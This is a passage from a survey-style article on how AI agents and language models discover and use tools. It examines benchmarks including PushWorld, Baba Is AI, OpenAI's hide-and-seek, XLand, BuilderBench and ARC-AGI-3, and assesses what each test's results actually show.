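| Layout and swap | 7% | 29.7% |
| Colours and swap | 19.4% | 33.1% |
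| All three | 4.4% | 24.4% |

The curious agent solved 29.7% of tasks that combined a new layout with a disguised tool, but only 2% of tasks with a new layout alone. This is odd, because an agent that can handle both changes together should be able to handle the new layout by itself. The agent did well only on test sets that included a swap.

A swap may make some levels easier. There are four possible swaps, one of which leaves the tool unchanged. If one of the other three made the food easy to reach, an agent could solve about a quarter of the levels in any set with swaps and almost none in the sets without them, which is roughly what happened. Wenke and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but they could check it as we checked the corridor, by searching each level for a solution that leaves the tool where it is. Without that check, the 40% is poor evidence that the agent recognised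 the tool despite its changed appearance. The results near zero are more informative, because they show that varied training did not teach the agent to use even an ordinary-looking tool in a new place.

### PushWorld

The trap-tube grid has one tool, which is always the same object. *PushWorld* (Kansky, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2023) contains puzzles in which any movable object might be a tool. The agent moves in four directions and can push any number of objects at once, and pushed objects push whatever is in front of them. Objects have different shapes, cannot rotate and stop as soon as the agent stops pushing. To solve a puzzle, the agent must get every red object to its marked position.

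In one of the harder puzzles, the agent has to get a red object through a gap in a wall. The gap is too narrow for the agent, and an obstacle blocks it. The agent is too large to get behind the obstacle and pull it away. A U-shaped object could hook round the obstacle, but another object is in the way. The agent has to move that object aside, drag the obstacle out with the U-shaped one, then go back for the object it moved aside and use it to push the red object through the gap. The object it moved aside is first an obstacle and then a tool, so an agent that labelled each object only once, as "tool" or "obstacle", would get stuck.

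The benchmark has 223 hand-made puzzles in four levels of difficulty. People typically solve Level 1 puzzles within seconds, Level 2 puzzles within a few minutes and Level 3 puzzles within 15 minutes, while Level 4 puzzles take longer.

Kansky and colleagues gave planners 30 minutes to solve each PushWorld puzzle. The best existing planner, a collection of several methods, solved 61.4% of the puzzles. A planner they wrote for PushWorld solved 69.1%, and it needed only 45 seconds per puzzle to match the existing planner's total.

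The new planner estimates how far it is from a solution by treating every object as a possible tool. To move an object to its target, something has to be in position to push it, and getting that pusher into position is a problem of the same kind. In simplified form, the estimate is

cost(object to target) = min [ 1 + distance left after the push + cost(pusher into position) ]

where the minimum is over all the possible pushes and pushers. If the agent can't reach the red object, the calculation may find that a blue object can push it, then work out how the agent could push the blue one. The estimate is rough. In one example it comes to 9 moves when the solution takes 12, because it ignores the steps that the agent needs to get back into position between pushes. The planner also explores states where an object, or a combination of two or three, is in a position it has not yet tried, much like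 the novelty bonuses for learning agents.

The learning agents did much worse. After training on all the Level 1 puzzles for 350 million steps, PPO solved only 6% of those same puzzles. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, solved less than 1%. The researchers did not try either agent on the harder levels.

The transfer tests used sets of easier generated puzzles, each with 2,000 for training and 200 for testing. Puzzles in the basic set had a 5 × 5 grid with three walls, one target object and one obstacle, each filling a single cell.

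| Puzzle set | PPO, training | PPO, test | DQN, training | DQN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 88.5% | 40.4% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Larger grids | 93.2% | 71.5% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| More shapes | 74.5% | 24.2% | 23.9% | 17.1% |
| Two targets | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| All variations | 21.2% | 5.7% | 11.4% | 10.1% |

PPO solved more than twice as many basic puzzles in training as in testing, which suggests that much of what it learned was probably specific to the training puzzles. DQN's smaller gap may mean that its knowledge transfers better, as Kansky and colleagues suggest, but DQN had also learned much less on most sets. PPO still solved about twice as many of the basic test puzzles as DQN.

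None of these figures isolates tool use. The generator checked that each easy puzzle had a solution, but not that the solution needed a tool, and many surely didn't. The hand-made puzzles do involve tools, but there was no separate set of them for testing the learning agents. The planners started with the exact rules, including that objects push one another, so their scores measure how well they search for a way to use a tool when they already know what objects can do.

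### Withholding a combination

A new layout can still pose essentially the same puzzle. In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, the Obelisk Team (2025) tried to guarantee that a test was new in kind while giving the agent everything it needed to solve it. The team trained an agent on the parts of a puzzle but never on all of them together.

In this puzzle, zombies chase the agent around a small grid world, and the agent loses reward when one touches it. "Angels" wander at random and kill any zombie they touch. A "killer block" is an object that the agent can carry and use once, either to kill a character or to break a door. The agent earns a reward whenever a zombie dies.

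In the test, the agent stands in the open among four zombies, with one killer block nearby. One closed room holds several angels and another holds a cow as a distraction. If the agent uses the block on a zombie, it has nothing left for the other three. The best solution is to break the angels' door and let them out.

Training levels could contain any two of zombies, angels and killer blocks, but never all three. The agent could therefore learn that killer blocks break doors and that angels kill zombies, but it had never been able to use one fact to exploit the other.

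We could train an agent for the corridor the same way. Each training level would have only two of the three kinds of object: boxes and switches, switches and doors, or boxes and doors. If switches look different when pressed, the agent could learn that boxes press them and that a door stays open while something presses its switch. The corridor would be the first level with all three.

The agent gets three practice trials of 30 steps before each real one. At test time, a separately trained world model simulates the practice trials. This model was not trained on the full combination either. The agent remembers what happened in the practice trials, but only the reward from the real trial counts.

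To make practice worthwhile, the researchers kept generating new training tasks and selected those on which the agent improved most from its first trial to its last. During training, they ran the practice trials in the real simulator instead of the world model, mainly for convenience.

In its first imaginary trial on the test, the fully trained agent rarely broke the angels' door. It did so more often in later trials. Its reward in the real trial was higher than in the first imaginary trial, though well below the maximum of 8. The low starting rate suggests that the agent had not simply picked up a habit of freeing angels, since it would then have freed them immediately.

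The team also checked whether practice affected the agent's choice. For this check, the agent practiced in the real simulator. The team changed the reward the agent received during practice when an angel killed a zombie, then watched what the agent did in the real trial.

| Reward during practice when an angel kills a zombie | Chance of opening the angels' door in the real trial |
|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 86% |
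| 0 | 61% |
| −4 | 25% |

The agent evidently used what it learned in practice. The 61% isn't necessarily the result of a leftover habit, because angels still protect the agent from zombies even when it earns nothing for the kills. The 25% is harder to justify, because freeing the angels would usually have lost the agent far more than it saved.

Practice in the real simulator gives the agent three practice attempts at the new task, so these percentages show that it learns quickly from trial and error. The trials in the world model are stronger evidence of foresight, because the agent had to rely on predictions about a combination it had never seen, but it did less well there. Replacing the world model with the simulator raised the share of correct choices to about 85%, and further tests showed that most of the loss came from the part of the model that predicts what happens next.

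The method guarantees that the combination is new, which most transfer tests cannot do. But the Obelisk Team tested only one puzzle and varied little more than which side the angels were on, so we do not know how many other new combinations the agent could handle.

### Baba Is AI

In all these tests, an object that works as a tool keeps working that way for the whole episode. In Baba Is You, a puzzle game by Arvi Teikari, the player can change what objects do. The game's rules are sentences made of word tiles that the player can push. Walls block the way while the tiles WALL, IS and STOP are in line. If the player pushes one of those tiles out of line, the player can walk through walls. If the tiles spell ROCK IS YOU, the player controls a rock.

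*Code over Words* (2026) contrasts Baba Is You with Sokoban and Minecraft, where a wall is always an obstacle. An agent that relies on what walls usually do will miss solutions in Baba Is You, much as people in Duncker's experiment missed a use for the box of tacks.

*Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on a simplified version of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The model receives the rules, an image of the starting position and ten example levels with their solutions. It then writes a plan rather than moving tiles itself. Each step in the plan makes a rule, breaks a rule or goes to an object. The answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the level's one winning plan.

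For the main test of transfer, the examples showed three types of plan:

1. Go to an object.
2. Make a rule, then go to an object.
3. Break a rule, then go to an object.

The test levels combined familiar steps in a new sequence, requiring the model to break a rule, make another and then go to an object. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash all did poorly. GPT-4o had scored perfectly on simpler levels with irrelevant objects and words, so its difficulty was not just with reading the image.

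On a harder group of levels, which looked alike but needed different plans, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 20%, GPT-4o 17% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15%. The results varied so much that this ranking means little. In one of these levels, the player is trapped in a room and has to switch from controlling Baba to controlling a key on the other side of the wall. The models' errors included planning to use objects that weren't in the level and claiming that a clear path was blocked.

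BALROG, a collection of games for testing language models, has its own version of Baba Is AI, with 40 puzzles that the model plays one move at a time. Each attempt scores either 0 or 100, according to Epoch AI's *BALROG*. BALROG's *Baba Is AI* reports that Llama 3.2 90B beat GPT-4o by 10% in text-only play, and that adding images generally made the models worse.

Those models are now old, and newer ones do far better at the original game. Migdał and Grabowski, in *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, extracted the game's levels and rules so that a model could play through text commands, and let it undo moves or restart. By August 2026, five models had solved all eight introductory levels in each of three attempts (Migdał, *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved 14 of the 15 levels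 in the next stage, with one attempt per level. No model solved the last one, a bonus level called Sunken Temple. A human streamer playing on the game's release day solved it, and got through the stage about four times as fast as Fable 5.

The models have clearly improved, but the tests have also become more forgiving. The 2024 models had to write a complete plan from one picture, while the 2026 models could try moves and undo them. Such details can decide the result. GPT-5.5 gave up on level 7 in *Baba is Agent*, a test from May 2026, but solved that level every time in Migdał and Grabowski's version.

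When a test uses a commercial game, the models may also have seen its solutions in training. Migdał and Grabowski used Fable 5 to search all 522 winning runs, including its own, for signs of recalled solutions. It found only one run in which a model recalled a walkthrough, which was for a different level and did not help. In a failed run, Gemini 3.5 Flash confidently misidentified a level as "Prison" and applied the solution for "Prison" to it.

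However, the models recognised the game and sometimes recalled how its rules work. Their success is therefore good evidence that they can combine known rules in levels whose solutions they have not memorised, but it is not evidence that they could have discovered what the word tiles do.

### What each test holds fixed

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Shortcut that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
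| Trap tube with animals | Positions of food and trap, or whether the trap works | The animal still needs to get food past a trap | Avoiding anything that looks like a trap |
| Trap tube in a grid | Layout, colours and the tool's appearance | What the tool does | Levels that a swap may have made easier |
| PushWorld's generated puzzles | Layout and sometimes shape | The rules of pushing | Puzzles that need no tool |
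| Withheld combination | Which elements appear together | How each element behaves | Trial and error, if practice uses the real simulator |
| Baba Is AI | The sequence of rule changes | The three kinds of step and the meanings of the words | Knowledge of the original game |

Some of these gaps are easy to close. A search with the tool removed would identify the grid levels that do not need it, and a world with invented rules would prevent a language model from relying on rules it remembers. It is harder to find out what an agent believes when it succeeds. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that won the first level of a game with a mistaken idea of its rules, then applied the same idea to the next level. The Obelisk Team's changed rewards come closest to addressing this problem, because they alter what the agent learns and show whether its choice changes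 too. Researchers could run a similar check in the corridor by letting an agent practise with a box too light to hold down the switch, then observing whether it still pushes the box.

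## Tool use in simulated physical worlds

A physics simulator works out how objects slide, tip and collide, so a slab can be a bridge, a ramp or a shield even if nobody programmed those uses. A box can be made too light to hold down a switch just by giving it a low weight, whereas a grid world needs a special rule for this.

Agents in simulated physical worlds sometimes find uses for objects that the designers did not know about, which is good evidence that nobody planted the discovery. But the evidence is harder to check than in grid worlds. Positions and forces vary continuously, so no search can list every state and prove that a level is unsolvable without a particular object, such as a box. Failures are also harder to interpret, because an agent may know what a tool is for and still drop it.

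### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI ran the best-known early experiment of this kind, reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). The researchers put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an 18-metre square with two movable ramps, three to nine movable boxes, and randomly placed walls and rooms. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

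A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody gets a reward. After that, each hider gets a reward of 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents learned by self-play, practising against one another while all using the same network. They were trained with PPO, which never solved the trap-tube grid without a curiosity bonus. In hide-and-seek, though, the agents receive a reward at every step once the seekers are free, and any improvement by one team gives the other a new problem to solve. This produced six strategies, one after another.

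| Strategy | Team | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a shelter from boxes and locking them | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Dragging a ramp to the shelter and jumping in | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding a box to the shelter | Seekers | About 380 million |
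| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | Later still |

After the hiders had locked away the ramps, the seekers dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. The team had expected the contest to end once the ramps were locked, and Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the forts but not this "box surfing". It works because an agent can propel itself without touching the ground, so if it grabs the box beneath it, the two move together. In Gibson's terms, the box affords riding to an agent that can move this way, though not to a person.

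In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues hoped to see a large fort around the food. The hiders instead pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in with long boxes.

Agents needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach the stage where they locked away the ramps. This took 34 hours on a large distributed system. Agents trained on batches of 16,000 or fewer chunks of experience, instead of 64,000, never reached that stage.

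The variety of the environments also affected how many strategies emerged. With random walls, all six appeared even when each team had a single player. Without walls, larger teams reached only four and single players two, and some hiders ran away carrying a box as a shield.

The researchers also trained agents on a count-based novelty bonus in the same world. These agents moved boxes most when the bonus counted only the boxes' positions, and much less when it counted everything an agent could observe, including rotation and speed. People would therefore have to choose in advance what to count, which was not necessary with competition.

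### What the hiders and seekers could reuse

Baker and colleagues then retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five other tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and with agents first trained using the novelty bonus.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting place | Slightly better than both |
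| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents trained from scratch, but slower |

The last result is the most informative, because these agents had already built shelters in millions of games. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. OpenAI concludes that the agents could move objects precisely but could not reuse that skill in other contexts after a small amount of retraining. The test may exaggerate the problem a little, since the researchers reset the network's final layer before retraining it. Even so, the agents seem to have learned a use for boxes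 that was tied to hiding from seekers.

### XLand

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to avoid such narrow skills by training agents on a wide range of games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, the environment for these games, in which a program builds 3D worlds from tiles, ramps and loose objects (cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours). Each player can carry objects and has one gadget, which either freezes an object for five seconds or makes an object or player vanish for three.

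The program also generates the rules. A goal combines simple facts about what is near, on, held by or visible to what, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". With about 200 such facts to choose from, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games. The agent receives its goal as a logical formula, along with what it sees and feels. A game lasts 900 steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the goal holds. It does not observe the reward while it plays, so it has to recognise for itself when the goal is met.

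Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach anything, so the training program ran each candidate task ten times. It kept the task only if random play did badly and the agent reliably beat random play but rarely scored highly. These thresholds changed as the agents improved. In one comparison, removing this filter cut performance by about 65%.

Early agents also tended to leave objects alone, since any change might spoil a goal they had already met. For the first two of five generations, the researchers replaced the reward r with

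|rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

which pays the agent for achieving the goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This made the agents interact with objects much more, and later generations, which learned partly by imitating earlier ones, returned to the ordinary reward.

The final test used 1,678 new pairings of world and game, each with seven sets of co-players, making 11,746 tasks. The last generation of agents earned some reward in 95% of them without further training, and the researchers found that the rest were impossible even for people. A task counts if the agent is rewarded on just one of its 900 steps, so the 95% figure measures breadth more than skill. The agent's median score was 112% of a standard set by other trained agents. This is better evidence of skill, but it doesn't compare the agent with people.

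Stooke and colleagues also found that about half an hour of extra training on a new task could greatly improve the agents' performance, while training from scratch often failed completely.

### Did the agents learn to build ramps?

In one XLand test, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it. No training world had started that way. The agent circled the raised block, then began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze it in place, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

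Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent might have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it might have learned to move things around whenever it did not know what to do.

In the forum thread *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, the opening poster calls ramp building the project's most impressive result but wonders whether DeepMind cherry-picked it. DeepMind's videos show several agents reaching high places with ramps and other methods. Yet in the paper's list of hand-written tests, the agents scored zero on "Tool Use Climb 1", which requires using objects to reach a higher floor. One possible explanation raised in the thread is that the zero is a misprint, since an image in DeepMind's blog post appears to show some reward on a tool-use task. Another guess, which would reconcile the zero with the videos, is that the agents can sometimes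 build one ramp but fail when they need several.

The throw was probably luck. The agent shows no sign of aiming the slab, and in another test it shuffled three cubes for most of a minute before it found the right arrangement. DeepMind points out that the agent's estimate of its future reward rose sharply when it saw the pyramid beyond the frozen slab, as if it understood that it had found a solution. But it had already frozen the slab by then, so the rise does not show that it froze the slab to make a ramp.

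Luck explains only part of the episode, however. The agent stopped throwing things and climbed the slab before it thawed, although its goal mentioned neither ramps nor slabs. It had met plenty of ramps in training. Most plausibly, it made a ramp by accident and then recognised it, which is less than invention but more than random movement. Comparing how often agents freeze slabs that have landed as ramps with how often they freeze slabs lying flat would help to test this explanation.

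### The Virtual Tools game

People find new uses for objects with far less practice. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, in *The Tools Challenge* (2019), built a two-dimensional physics game to study how. In each of its 20 levels, the player has to get a red object into a green area and keep it there for a second. The player chooses one of three unfamiliar shapes and places it somewhere in the scene, then cannot act again while the objects move under gravity. A shape might knock a ball into a cup, prop up a bridge or stop something from falling in the way. After a failure, the player resets the level and tries again.

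People usually fail at first but rarely need more than five to ten attempts. One player realised at once that a platform needed support, then tried all three shapes before finding that the smaller pillar worked. Another made a tool swing round a fixed platform to hit the ball. Six pairs of levels look almost identical but need different solutions, so a player cannot just repeat what worked before.

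Allen and colleagues explain this speed with a model called "Sample, Simulate, Update".

To *sample* an action, the model picks one of the three tools at random, then picks an object that can move and proposes placing the tool above or below it. This rules out most of the useless placements, because a tool has no effect unless it touches something.

It then *simulates* the action four times in an imagined version of the game. The imagined collisions are slightly random, because people predict collisions imprecisely. For each run, the model notes how close the red object gets to the green area, compared with how close it would have got with no tool:

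score = average of (closest distance with the tool ÷ closest distance without it)

If the ball gets no closer than 10 cm without a tool, and the four simulations bring it within 1, 2, 2 and 3 cm, the score is 0.2. When the score is low enough, the model tries the action in the real game. It evaluates only about five proposals between attempts.

Finally, it *updates* its preferences. After each simulated or real attempt, it becomes more likely to propose actions similar to those that nearly worked. It can also return to its original way of sampling to abandon a bad idea. In one example, the model tries an action that fails, then simulates dropping a heavy block on the right-hand side. The real drop falls just short, so it drops the block from higher up and succeeds.

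The model matched human performance well across the 20 levels. It fitted significantly better than deep reinforcement learning, and better than a version that learned from failures by adjusting its simulator. This suggests that people who fail at a level mostly revise their plan rather than their understanding of physics.

The comparison with hide-and-seek agents is unfair in one respect, because people start the game with years of experience with falling and colliding objects. The model has a built-in simulator, so it does not explain where this knowledge comes from. The game also shows players which objects are tools and allows only one placement per attempt. It tests how people find a use for a given tool, but not whether they would notice that they needed one.

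### One arm, three tools

A tool's shape can make some movements easy and others impossible. In *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use in a Reaching and Dragging Task*, Nguyen and Choe (2020) trained a simulated arm with three joints and a gripper to bring an object to the bottom of an arena. The object started out of reach, so the arm had to grasp a tool shaped like a T, an L or an I. One network learned to use all three tools from images and the arm's joint positions.

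| Tool | Success rate | Average steps per attempt (limit 500) |
|---|---|---|
| T-shaped | 62% | 281 |
| L-shaped | 50% | 303 |
| I-shaped | 45% | 375 |

When the tip of the L-shaped tool pointed away from the object, the arm manoeuvred the tool round the object and hooked it in 60% of the successful attempts examined, much as it would with the T-shaped tool. In the other 40%, it swept the object down with the shaft alone. (The paper's text reverses these percentages, but its breakdown by position agrees with the figures here.) Hooking was much more common when the object was high up, where it could easily slip off a straight shaft.

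With the I-shaped tool, which has no hook, the arm made a wide sweep in 71% of successes and hit the object by swinging the tool like a bat in 11%. It occasionally threw a tool at the object.

Nobody had programmed the hitting or throwing, but the reward explains much of this behavior. The arm earned small amounts for approaching the tool, grasping it and touching the object with it, so it had to discover how to use a tool but not that it needed one. It then earned 300 for finishing, plus 3 for every step left over, regardless of how it moved the object. Nguyen and Choe tested the arm with the three tool shapes it had trained on, so the results show flexibility with familiar tools but don't show whether it could use new ones.

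### BuilderBench

More recently, researchers have asked whether language models can make such discoveries. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a simulated robot arm, some cubes and a list of positions where cubes must end up. The agent can experiment over several episodes. The team designed the 51 tasks by hand and released the simulator openly, whereas outside researchers could not readily use XLand.

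One of the simplest puzzles is a T made of one cube with two side by side on top. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies 2 cm from the middle, exactly above the edge of the cube below, and the slightest disturbance can topple the upper cubes. If the agent turns the bottom cube by 45°, its corners reach 2√2, or about 2.8 cm, from the middle, and both upper cubes stay in place.

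Other tasks need counterweights. Suppose a cube's centre is 0.5 cm beyond the edge of its support. The cube will fall unless the agent puts another cube on its inner end. If the second cube is centred 1 cm inside the edge, their combined centre of mass is 0.25 cm inside, so they balance.

But the first cube would fall while the arm fetched the second, so the agent has to prop it up with a temporary scaffold, then remove the scaffold once the counterweight is in place. Like the box in the corridor, the scaffold holds something in position while the agent is busy elsewhere. The hardest examples combine these ideas. A leaning tower of seven cubes needs two scaffolds, and the agent has to reuse the first as part of the tower. Another task specifies positions for three cubes, but the agent can complete it only by using two more as counterweights.

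In a revised version of the study, Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models could call ready-made routines for actions such as picking up a cube and placing it at a chosen position and angle. The best harness gave them three episodes and let them keep written notes on what they learned. On 23 easy tasks, which need only picking and placing, agents with notes succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. On 27 hard tasks, the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash with notes, solved two.

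The models seldom tried things to see what would happen. On the T puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 put an upper cube in the same unstable place three times in its first episode. By the third episode, it had decided that two cubes out of three was the best possible result. In its notes, it listed "angling" as a possible solution but an unlikely one. Its placing routine had a setting for the cube's angle, so it could have tested the idea with a single command.

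The agent clearly failed to explore an option it already had. But each result comes from a single run, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores only reflect models from early 2026. Reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch did even worse. In a simplified version with only a gripper, none of the methods succeeded on the more complex structures of up to four cubes.

### Adapting a robot to new tools

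By November 2026, a language model could help a real robot adjust to tools it had never held. In *A²-VLA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They recorded people operating the robot with 5 to 12 tools per task. The three tasks were moving a keyring between pegs, cutting sand and putting it in a bowl, and lifting a plate onto a higher rack.

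GPT-6 Astra rebuilt each recorded scene in simulation and identified which part of the tool acted on the object. For the keyring, this was a short stretch near the tip that could hook the ring. The system describes that part with 12 numbers, including its position and direction. Given a new tool, it looks for a similar part and adapts the recorded movement so that the new part follows the same path as the old one. In one simulated trial, the chosen part missed the ring. In the next, it tilted forward and the ring slid off. In the third, the hook stayed level and lifted the ring. The system then passes the 12 numbers to the policy that controls the real robot.

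In simulation, this worked 86.1% of the time with new tools, but 37.8% of the time when GPT-6 Astra had to identify the right part without running trials. Real robots did much worse.

| Method | Success with practised tools | Success with new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 22.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra moving the arm directly | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Full method without simulated trials | 35.3% | 22.0% |
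| Full method | 46.0% | 35.3% |
| Policy with a person describing the tool | 54.0% | 47.3% |

The simulated trials helped, especially with new tools. Success rose by a further 12 points when a person described the tool, which is roughly what the system loses because its own descriptions are imperfect. But the robot still failed more than half the time when a person had told it which part of the tool to use, so most of the remaining difficulty is in the movement.

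Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when the robot can adapt an old movement to the new tool. As in the counterfactual tests with substitute hockey sticks, people had already shown the robot what kind of tool the task required and how to use it.

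## Language models in games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that give an agent neither a demonstration nor a goal. The agent has to work out what the objects do, what counts as winning and how to achieve it. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, the best language models scored below 1%. By November, one model had scored 100%. Part of this rise came from better models, and the rest came from better harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its memory and carries out its actions.

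### The design of the games

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent may have up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on any cell, and the game waits for it to act. The standard prompt tells a language model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

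The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. Each game also has to differ from the others. The team checks this by asking whether one program that solves two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar.

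The first level of a game is an easy introduction. Later levels add mechanics and combine them with earlier ones, so an agent has to carry over what it has learned.

The team also checks that levels are hard to beat by luck. A program that acts at random must not beat any level after the first within a million steps. Another program maps a level's states and the actions that connect them, much like the 16-state table for the corridor, and estimates how often random play would win. Random play may win at most one attempt in 10,000, although first levels can be easier. It beats the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 attempts, and the corridor once in five. These checks do not remove an object and search again, so they can't establish that a level requires that object.

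Ten people tried each game, and the team kept it only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private" and are used to test models that run on their makers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games will leak. The last 55 are fully private and are used to score an annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

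### Scoring by actions

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the agent completes the level in a actions, its score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the corridor were a level and the median person took 14 actions, including a few to find out what the switch does.

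| Agent's actions | h/a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2, capped at 1.15 | 132% |
| 14 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 28 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 70 | 0.2 | 4% |

Squaring the ratio makes trial and error expensive, since an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Official tests stop the agent at five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, but the formula squares the ratio after capping it.)

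Later levels count for more. In the paper's example of a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. An agent that scores 100%, 100% and 49% on the first three levels and then gets stuck earns

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.49) / 15 = 29.8%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6/15, or 40%. An agent therefore has to finish every level of every game to score 100% overall, but it doesn't have to match people on every level, because quick solutions to some levels can make up for slow ones to others.

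Only actions in the game count, so an agent can reason, run code and reread old observations without penalty. This favours an agent that thinks for a long time before it moves.

Most people score well below 100% by this measure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

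### Finding out what an object is for

In ls20, the player uses four movement keys and must open an exit. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, explain that one object on the board changes the shape of a key, and the player must use it to activate the exit. By the broad definition, the object that changes the key is a tool. Nothing on the screen labels the object or the key. The second level adds pellets that restore the player's supply of steps, and the third gives the key a colour as well as a shape. By the eighth, the player can see only part of the board.

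In another public game, cd82, the player has to reproduce a small pattern shown in the corner of the screen. One key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The container's angle determines which side gets the paint, so the player has to turn it before dipping it.

ARC Prize studied how Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 played the public games in spring 2026. In cd82, Opus 4.7 learned what the rotation key did by its fourth step and saw the paint by its sixth. It scored zero because it never combined the two, much like Köhler's Sultan with his second box. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand and ls20 as a version of Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a ball, so it spent its actions testing things the objects could not do.

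In a third public game, ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while treating a click as a teleport for its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and got no further.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the model's maker offers to its customers.

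| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* dates the 100% score to 17 November. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from a news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The ranking depends on the setup, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but loses to it with the Provider Adapter.

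Many other models still score far lower. In September and October, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%, a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%, according to ARC Prize.

### Keeping the reasoning and compressing the history

OpenAI examined its own model's play after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and it found two problems with the harness.

The model reasoned privately before each action, and the standard harness discarded this reasoning afterwards. The model's input still included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them. OpenAI describes the model as having to figure out the game again at every step.

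The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 frames. The sixth level of the public game vc33 takes a person about 50 actions. If a model took the same number, the harness would have deleted its first moves before it finished the level.

OpenAI kept the private reasoning as part of the conversation and switched from deletion to *compaction*, in which a summary replaces a history that has grown too long. An agent in the corridor could then keep the conclusion "the door shuts when nothing is on the switch" long after losing the frames that showed it.

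On the 25 public games, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its text output by a factor of six. The model also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI reports only the combined effect on the score, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

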